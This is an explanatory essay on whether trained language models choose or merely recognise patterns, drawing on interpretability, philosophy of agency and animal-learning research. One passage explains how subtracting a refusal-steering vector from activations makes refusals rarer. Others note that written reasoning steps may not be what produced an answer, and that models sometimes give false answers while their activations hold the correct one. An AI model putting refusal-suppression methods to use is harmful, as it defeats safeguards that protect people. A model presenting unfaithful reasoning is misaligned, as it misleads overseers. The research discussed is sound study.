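# Whether a trained neural network chooses or only recognises patterns

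## How a trained network produces an output, and what is in dispute

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights by working through examples. The most widely used networks today are large language models, which take in text and produce more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, answer questions, write programs, recommend one laptop over another and decline some requests.

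Some people say that a trained model chooses its answer. Others say that it recognises a pattern and continues it without choosing. Both sides tend to assume that only one of these descriptions can be right. Several of their arguments depend on one particular step between the prompt (the text that a user types in) and the reply.

### From weights to a reply

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Training sets the weights. The designers pick a measure of error, called the loss, and an algorithm runs examples through the network and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. The designers set up this process but do not specify what the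 network learns from it.

For a language model, the loss measures how well the network predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given "To be or not to", a good network assigns a high probability to "be". Developers first train the network on this task alone, with text that often runs to trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. Developers fine-tune the model first on selected examples of prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of responses. Most refusals of harmful requests result from post-training. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a language model can only predict tokens, an inference they call the redescription fallacy, because training continues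 past next-token prediction and because a training objective does not fully describe the model it produces.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token of the input first becomes a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers. Every layer then does two things to these vectors. An operation known as attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". A second block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (with some detail left out) as

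new vector = old vector + attention output + output of the second block.

The intermediate numbers the network computes are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. The network then turns the final vector at the last position into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Before this step, the operator can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them.

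| Token | Score | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. Temperature changes how often the lower-ranked candidates are sampled, but never the order of the candidates. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, while a temperature near 0 gives the top token almost all the probability. The name comes from an analogy with statistical mechanics, and operators typically apply the setting when using a model, not when training it, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

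The last step is to pick one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so A comes up in about 67 draws out of 100 at temperature 1 and about 87 at temperature 0.5. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, because one occasionally comes up and can derail the text. The network only supplies the scores, and a few lines of ordinary code with a random-number generator select the token after the forward pass.

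*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that softmax has the same form as the "choice probabilities" of discrete choice theory, the branch of statistics that economists use to model, for example, whether commuters take the bus or the car. Since the same formula describes both tokens and commuters, who presumably do choose, the arithmetic alone doesn't support either side.

The system then appends the drawn token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes. Each randomly drawn token becomes part of the input to later passes, so if the first token drawn is "Sorry", every later pass processes a reply that already begins with an apology.

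The loop also allows chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers now post-train some models, usually called reasoning models, to do this by default. The written steps serve as input to later passes, and Millière and Buckner note that this lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that no single forward pass could handle. However, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

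### Reading and changing the activations

Researchers have two main ways to find out what happens inside a forward pass, and the difference between them matters for every claim about what a network "considers".

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For example, the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To test whether a model's activations distinguish singular from plural subjects, researchers collect them on many sentences, label each sentence by the number of its subject, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

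A network's activations may contain information that no later layer uses, left over from earlier processing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews research in which probes recovered the correct answer from the activations of models whose written answer was false. The presence of the correct answer was not enough to prevent the false one.

Probes can also mislead about what information a network contains. A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, such as how common a word is, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. As a check, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe gets 90 per cent right on real labels and 85 per cent on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to fit labels. The check guards against false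 readings, but a probe that passes it still shows only that the information is present.

To show that a network uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to intervene. They can delete the component of the activations along the direction the probe identified, then let the forward pass continue. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number this way in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been relying on that information. Unchanged behaviour would have been weaker evidence that the model did not rely on it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

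Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one from them. To steer refusals, researchers run the model on prompts that it refuses and on comparable prompts that it answers, average the activations in each group, and subtract the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. The resulting vector points roughly from answering towards refusing. Adding it during a forward pass, at a strength the researchers set, makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them rarer. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that interventions of this kind can strongly change refusal behaviour without changing any weights.

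Such a result is evidence that whatever the vector encodes influences the behaviour. It does not explain the behaviour, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or push the network along a path it would not normally take. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal correspond to clearly different directions in the activations, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Someone could easily have concluded from the steering result alone that refusal was one simple thing.

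### Three questions in one

The question whether a model "chose" runs together at least three others, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One disputed question is whether the network selects among outputs, where selecting means producing one of several possible outputs by any process. Many tokens were possible and one was produced, so something selected it, though it is debatable whether that was the network, the random draw or the two together.

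Another question is whether the network deliberates, meaning that it represents more than one option, evaluates them, and uses that evaluation to determine its output. We can't tell from a probability of 0.67 for one token and 0.24 for another, because those figures could come from a comparison inside the network or from a computation that never represented the alternatives as alternatives. Probes and interventions are useful for distinguishing these cases.

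The last dispute is whether the outcome is the network's own in a sense that matters for responsibility. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) compares a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Both caused what happened, but only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment that he can be asked to justify or take back. Measuring activations cannot by itself settle which person a language model more closely resembles, because the answer also depends on what responsibility requires.

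A system can deliberate without being held responsible for the result. A conventional chess program compares many moves before it plays one, which fits the definition of deliberation, but nobody blames it for losing. People may also be responsible for a network's output however the network works. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when designers build randomness into a system, culpability moves from the particular output to their decision to build that distribution of outputs, and that its degree depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the rare bad ones.

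The three are easy to confuse. For example, a user asks a chat assistant how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the reply begins "Sorry, I can't help with that."

A refusal can be described briefly in terms of selection. After this prompt, the network gave most of the probability to tokens that open a refusal, the sampler drew one of them, and later passes continued the text from there. Suppose the three tokens in the worked example were "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and only the first leads to a refusal. An operator could then raise the refusal rate from 67% to 87% by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, without changing any weights.

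Researchers who study refusals often describe them as deliberate decisions. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, say that chat models without a chain of thought "must decide whether to refuse" before they produce the first token of a response. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ends with the hope that its findings can help calibrate more finely "when, how, and on what grounds" models decline. Taken literally, these phrases imply that the model had the options of helping and refusing, and a reason to favour one. They may also be shorthand for the outcome being largely fixed early in the process, and the wording alone does not show which is meant.

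*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, takes the vocabulary of ownership further. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it says that when Claude does not help, it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". A conscientious objector refuses because of his own convictions and is prepared to answer for the refusal. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues are open about using terms normally reserved for humans. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text it was trained on, and they think that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. Their language is thus partly a means of shaping the model and should not be read as a finding about what the model already is.

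The same word sometimes has different meanings in two of these vocabularies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on grounds of safety, and uses "shared commitment" to mean a structure in the activations that both have in common. Keshet holds that language models lack commitment, because it requires an agent that takes its actions as its own. The two papers could therefore appear to contradict each other even if they agreed on every measurement.

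Sceptics argue that talk of choice misdescribes these systems. Bender and colleagues gave this view its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", in 2021, though Millière and Buckner note that Bender's group was mainly concerned with whether the output means anything, not with rote copying. Keshet argues that a language model maps inputs to probabilities, a random draw then selects the output, and neither step involves deliberation or commitment.

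The opposing camp holds that ordinary words such as "answer" apply literally to language models. Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, that they are entitled to trust the same practice when a language model answers one, and that answering requires beliefs and intentions. Other philosophers accept part of this view. Butlin, also in 2025, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think that many systems built on language models arguably meet that standard, but that they lack desires in Butlin's fuller sense because designers specify most of their goals.

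## What "mere pattern recognition" means

People who deny that a language model chooses its answers often argue that it only recognises patterns. This can mean several things, some of which are compatible with choosing. For example, when a model receives "47 + 38 =" and produces "85", at least four different accounts of how it did so are called pattern recognition.

| Claim | How the network gets to "85" |
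|---|---|
| Retrieval | It reproduces "47 + 38 = 85", which occurred in its training text |
| Interpolation | It combines what it learned from similar sums, such as 47 + 37 and 48 + 38 |
| Content-specific association | It relies on links between these particular numbers, with no procedure that works for numbers in general |
| Learned mapping | Training gave it weights that turn this input into this output, by whatever means |

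A network that added digits column by column and carried the one would be doing more than retrieval, interpolation or content-specific association, but it would still be a learned mapping.

### A learned mapping of any kind

If "pattern recognition" means applying a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, every trained network does it, because training produces weights that turn inputs into outputs. That would include a network that compared ten chess moves and played the best one. Used this broadly, the term does not distinguish networks that choose from networks that don't.

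Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, explains the limits of the phrase "pattern matching" with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr separated the problem a system solves from the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and both of these from the physical parts that carry out the steps. Kelly accepts "pattern matching" as a fair account of the problem, because training rewards the prediction of likely tokens. But we learn almost nothing from it about the representations and steps. He compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the landscape it did.

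The same gap appears in an argument by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. He holds that when we prompt a model with "The capital city of the Netherlands is", we are really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, replies that models become good at this task by forming internal representations that nobody explicitly trained them to form. For instance, they group "of the Netherlands" with "the capital city", and their vectors for related words have regular geometric relations. Van Dijk adds that none of this requires the model to "really" understand the prompt. Shanahan could accept these findings and keep his description of the task, but he could no longer use it to support a conclusion about what the model lacks.

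Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for any argument that a system lacks a capacity merely because a simpler description of its workings leaves the capacity out. They point out that the same reasoning would deny that a piano can produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and that a brain can think, because it is a collection of firing neurons. "It only predicts tokens" and "it only multiplies matrices" are arguments of this kind. They need a further premise, that nothing which fits the simpler description could have the capacity.

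A low-level description of a program sometimes does show that the program lacks a capacity. For example, a program that predicts each word from only the word before it must make the same prediction after "The keys to the cabinet" as after "The key to the cabinet", because in both cases it can use only "cabinet". We therefore know from its design, without running a test, that it cannot make verbs agree with distant subjects. Complexity theory sets similar limits for transformers. Millière and Buckner note that transformers provably cannot solve some problems unless developers change the design or the way the model generates its answer. The description "It multiplies matrices" implies no comparable limit on choosing, because matrix multiplications combined with simple functions can carry out a huge range of procedures, including comparing options.

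### Retrieval and Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave a famous example of a system whose mechanism counts against its having a capacity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because only finitely many strings of text can be typed in an hour. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

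When the user types a sentence, A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence. It has a sensible reply to anything the user could type in the hour. Block nonetheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

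One objection is that this proves too much, because every machine owes its abilities to its designers. Block answers that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, just as people raised by skilful parents do. But if his table prints a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares the table to a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability. The comparison applies to a language model whenever it reproduces a passage from its training text, because a human author wrote that passage.

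Block holds that the machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, but he admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is, which weakens his argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

When several stored conversations match what the user has typed, the machine picks one at random. So it does select among outputs, but it evaluates nothing during the conversation. The programmers did all the evaluating in advance. A transcript of sensible replies is therefore not enough to show that the system deliberated, however we define intelligence.

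A real language model cannot be a complete table of this kind, for reasons of size. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. The number of possible texts is

50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 8 × 10^469.

A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is too few to store even one bit for each possible text. Even if only one text in every 10^400 made sense, about 8 × 10^69 would remain, still far too many to store.

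This leaves open the possibility that a network stores common texts and handles the rest in some other way. Networks can memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned labels that researchers had randomly assigned to millions of data points, so there was no rule to learn. Language models also repeat some training passages word for word. But in their later survey, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount.

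Retrieval thus explains some outputs but not all of them. Millière and Buckner suggest treating it as a null hypothesis, which researchers assume until the evidence refutes it. This seems right if researchers apply it case by case. A model may well have stored "47 + 38 = 85", but there are nearly 10^40 sums of two twenty-digit numbers, so a model that reliably gets randomly chosen ones right isn't looking them up.

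Someone with unlimited paper could write out a network's probabilities for every possible text up to any fixed length, producing a lookup table that matches the network exactly on those texts. The same could be done for a network that deliberates, so the fact that such a table could be written is not evidence that a network works by consulting one.

### Interpolation and changed conditions

A sceptic who gives up on retrieval can argue instead that models interpolate. On this view, models blend what they learned from their training examples, so they succeed on inputs that resemble those examples and fail on inputs that don't. Statisticians use the term "extrapolation" for predictions on inputs with little or no training data nearby.

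Whether an input is "nearby" depends on how similarity is measured. The sum 47 + 38 is close to 47 + 37 and far from 1,206 + 5,511 if similarity means shared digits, but all three are much the same if it means being solved by the same column-addition procedure. If sceptics can choose the measure after seeing the result, they can count any success as interpolation, and their claim becomes as uninformative as calling the network a learned mapping. The claim is informative only if they specify beforehand which inputs count as far away.

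Researchers can test whether a model only blends similar training examples by controlling what it is trained on. In one such experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The models then made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two, which is hard to explain as blending.

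Networks have done worse on other tests. In 2022 Yao and Koller found that standard transformers were almost perfect at using known words in familiar grammatical structures, but failed almost completely at structures they had not met in training, such as phrases nested more deeply than before. Two years later, Wu, Qiu and colleagues traced part of this failure to quirks in the test's answer format. The same kind of network did significantly better once they removed the quirks. Low scores on new structures may therefore be partly due to the test.

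Even if a network only interpolates, it might still be able to choose. Millière and Buckner point to an empiricist tradition, going back to David Hume, that treats flexible copying of abstract patterns from past experience as the basis of creativity and rational decision-making. A follower of Hume could accept the sceptic's account of how the network works but deny that it lacks anything needed for choosing.

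Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that keeps performing well when conditions change must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which things influence which, and how strongly. Correlations alone don't provide this information. A system that had learned only that a falling barometer goes with rain would wrongly expect rain when someone pushed the needle down.

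The measure of performance is regret, which is the best expected score any policy could achieve minus the expected score the agent achieves. The changes in conditions are "local interventions", such as forcing a variable to a fixed value or shifting it by a fixed amount, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's decisions have zero regret under all such mixtures, then those decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

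The proof works by finding the probability at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent gets one point for guessing correctly whether a hidden lamp is on. With probability p, which the agent knows, an experimenter turns on the lamp's switch. Otherwise she forces the lamp off directly. If turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability q, then the lamp is on with probability pq, and the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when pq passes 0.5. If a perfect guesser changes its answer at p = 0.625, the experimenter can work out that q, the strength of the causal link between the switch and the lamp, is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

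The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines its score. This allows for classification and prediction, but it leaves out games and conversations, where each move changes what comes next.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed response would always do.
- Regret must stay low across all mixtures of local interventions.
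- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned ones, such as those in which a variable affects the spread of the outcomes but never their average.

Later work may relax the restriction on decisions that affect the environment, a case called mediation. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to agents "even under mediation".

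The theorem also leaves open whether the network itself contains a causal model. An outsider can reconstruct one from the agent's decisions, but a table listing the best decision for every possible mixture would allow the same reconstruction. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, consider this possibility for an agent deciding whether to walk or take the bus. They reply that the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals, which is infeasible in any complex setting. A real system would have to encode general facts, such as "rain makes walking worse". This is the argument from size again, and I think it succeeds for the same reason.

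However, the theorem is conditional, and the failures of language models on altered tasks are a reason to doubt that the models fully meet its condition.

### Particular associations and general procedures

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2023 distinction between content-specific and general computations makes the sceptic's claim more precise. A content-specific computation depends on the contents, as when a model has learned to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A general computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are. For example, anyone may infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whether P is about cats or interest rates. Calling networks pattern recognisers would be informative if they could perform only content-specific computations, and researchers can test whether that is so by examining the computations inside them.

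Othello-GPT is the best-known test case. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. Li and colleagues (2023) trained the network, a transformer, only on transcripts of moves. In Millière and Buckner's account, probes could then read the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations to encode a different disc on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board. The transcript had not changed, so using it to look up stored games cannot explain the new predictions.

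Analyses from 2024 by jylin04 and colleagues and by Vafa and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact, consistent procedure. These heuristics are many narrow rules that sometimes conflict but give a reliable answer when the network adds them together. The network thus has an internal board that it uses, but it arrives at that board by something close to what the sceptic describes. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves, although researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network.

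Wu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of a general procedure. They trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables. Given "a = 7, b = a, c = b", for example, the network has to follow the chain back from c to find that its value is 7. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later developed a mechanism that uses attention to move information along the chain. Interventions on the activations indicated that this mechanism does not depend on which variables or values are involved. This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers can learn only content-specific associations, but weaker evidence about chat assistants, which learn from ordinary text rather than a single formal task.

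In language models, the two kinds of computation seem to compete. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow. Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models can form a general circuit for arguments of this type, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when logic and belief conflict. People make similar mistakes, and we do not usually conclude that they cannot reason. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave people and models several reasoning tasks, and both did better when the logical answer was also the believable one.

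The sceptic's best evidence comes from models that fail when a problem's wording or setting changes but the procedure for solving it stays the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They also describe a transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 on a stream of small artificial languages. It matched human accuracy on new instructions, but critics, including Woydt and colleagues in 2025, showed that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included.

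In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, on puzzles. It was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of travellers, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles, because they are rare on the web. Critics objected that the study's hardest puzzles ran into limits on output length and that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but neither objection applies to these two small cases.

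If the model had applied a general search procedure equally well to both puzzles, the shorter one should have been easier. Familiarity evidently mattered a great deal. But the model may still have a general procedure that something else overrode, as in the case of the roses. Developers have also since replaced this model with much stronger ones. The evidence supports the claim that language models often rely on particular associations where a general procedure would work better, but not the claim that they have only those associations.

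### Recognition in human decisions

Research on human experts gives a reason to doubt that recognition is an alternative to choosing, as the sceptic claims and the argument has so far assumed. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviews covered more than 150 points at which a commander could have acted differently.

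Klein had expected the commanders to compare at least a couple of options, but in roughly four cases out of five they had not. They recognised the situation as a familiar type and so had a sense of what to aim for, what to watch, what would happen next and what to do. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. When a commander had time, he checked the action by imagining how it would go. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan or moved on to the next one that came to mind.

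In one incident, a rescue team had to lift a semi-conscious woman from the metal supports of a road sign, where she had landed after falling from an overpass. The officer in charge considered three options one at a time, without ranking them against each other. He pictured his crew trying to attach one type of harness and saw that it would not work in her position. He rejected another for similar reasons, then pictured a ladder belt working and ordered it.

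The officer with the harnesses deliberated in the sense used here, because he evaluated more than one option, one after another. A commander who acted on the first plan that came to mind barely deliberated, if at all. Yet it would be strange to deny that sending a crew into a building, or pulling it out, was a decision. The commanders often told Klein that they had not been making choices at all, though they had given orders that they could explain and had to answer for. If those orders were decisions, then evidence that a network recognised a familiar kind of prompt is not, by itself, evidence that it did not decide.

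## What choosing requires

Whether Klein's fire commanders made choices depends on what choosing requires. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed conditions for it, some so weak that a thermostat meets them and others so strong that people often fail them. Five cases bring out the differences:

- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.
- A digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that one wasp did this forty times.
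- A commuter sets out for the shops on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the turning for his office.
- A conventional chess program searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects.
- A language model that developers have post-trained as a chat assistant recommends a restaurant.

Some of the wasps Fabre studied gave up after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in, as Fred Keijzer pointed out in 2013. Philosophers often use the wasp as a symbol of mindless routine, and the example here is limited to the wasp that never gave up.

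### Selection among outputs

On the weakest account, any selection among outputs is a choice, and all five cases count as selection. Computer scientists use the word "agent" in a similarly undemanding way. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) explains that they apply it to any system that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through devices such as motors. An automatic door fits this description.

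Philosophers usually set a more demanding standard for choosing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil start from Helen Steward's idea that agents are "entities that things can be up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. The more demanding accounts are attempts to explain this difference.

### Selecting an output for what it brings about

A stronger account would require the system to select an output because of what that output would bring about. Psychologists call this goal-directed control. Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a system with goal-directed control separately represents how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to which outcomes. It uses both to calculate the expected value of each action, then takes the action with the highest value. A system under habitual control stores a value for each action without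 representing the outcome.

Suppose a rat gets a food pellet on half of its lever presses and values a pellet at 10. A goal-directed rat works out that a press is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. A habitual rat has stored the number 5 for pressing. Both press the lever, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. But if the pellet's value falls to −4, the goal-directed rat calculates 0.5 × −4 = −2, while the habitual rat's stored number is still 5.

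Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment in 1981 that used this difference. It had three stages:

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received another kind free, whether or not they pressed.
2. With no lever available, they made one of the foods unattractive by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, after they had eaten it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
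3. They gave the rats access to the lever again and counted the presses, but no pellets arrived.

The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been sick, so a general effect of sickness could not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to a pellet they disliked, because pressing produced no pellets in the last stage. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad.

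Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on the length of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less afterwards. Rats that had earned 500 also developed an aversion to the pellets, but they pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Dickinson interpreted this to mean that long practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggered the press regardless of the outcome.

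Later experiments complicate the claim that practice produces habits. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained with two levers that produced different foods remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Tricomi and colleagues found in 2009 that people with extensive practice kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, but de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. The distinction between the two kinds of control does not depend on how quickly one turns into the other.

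The thermostat fails the outcome test. If an electrician replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would turn it on in a cold room and leave it on. The wasp keeps repeating her inspections even though she learns nothing new from them. The commuter's turn is a habit in Dickinson's sense, because going to the office has no value to him on a Saturday. But the chess program passes. If a programmer changes the rules so that the player who loses all his pieces wins, and changes the scoring to match, the program starts giving its pieces away on the next move without retraining.

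A devaluation test for a language model is easy to set up but hard to interpret. Suppose a user who has been asking for seafood restaurants mentions that she has become allergic to fish. A good assistant stops recommending those restaurants. But the model's training text probably contains many conversations in which people avoid foods they are allergic to, so the model may have learned this response directly. Adams and Dickinson knew everything their rats had learned about the lever and the food. A comparable test of a language model would need an action, an outcome and a change in value that had never appeared together in its training text.

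### Learning what an output leads to

The rats with long training pressed out of habit, but they had acquired the habit because pressing brought food. Butlin bases his account of agency on this kind of history in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022).

He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske counts the pecking as action because an internal state causes it and the bird learned this connection partly because the state correlates with red pellets. A thermostat's internal state also tracks its surroundings and causes its output, but the thermostat has learned nothing.

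Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is too inclusive. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, a pattern of activations comes to cause the output "panda" because it correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal.

What AlexNet lacks, he argues, is any way to learn from the effects of its outputs. Its training is supervised, which means that it receives the correct answer for each image, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system instead receives a numerical reward, and its output affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it may have to give up a small reward now to reach a larger one later. Butlin therefore says that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

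- At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs in a way that it has partly learned.
- The process that shapes these outputs, including the learning, is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a system can acquire this sensitivity. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

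R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

For example, suppose a maze offers 1 point for turning left, which ends the game. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a room with a button worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the system corrects the whole error each time. When it first presses the button, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for the button rises to 10. The next time it turns right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for turning right rises to 9. Its estimate for turning left is at most 1, so it now ranks turning right higher, even though this earns nothing immediately.

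This system meets Butlin's conditions but would fail a devaluation test. If the designer made the button worthless, the stored 9 would not change until the system went through the maze again. The commuter's turn also counts as an action on Butlin's account, even on a Saturday, because he learned it as a way to get to work. The wasp's routine does not count if it is innate.

By contrast, Butlin does not count a program as an agent if it only plans with a model of its environment supplied by its programmer. Such planning may be very effective, but it involves no learning. On his view, a conventional chess program is not an agent if people wrote both its rules and its scoring, but it would be one if it had learned its scoring by reinforcement learning.

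The most debatable consequence of Butlin's account is that a network can behave just like an agent without being one. Engineers can record what a reinforcement-learning system does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin says the copy is not an agent because its own training was not sensitive to instrumental value. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Critics may reasonably find this odd. On his account, examining a finished network cannot fully settle whether it is an agent, because that depends partly on how it was trained.

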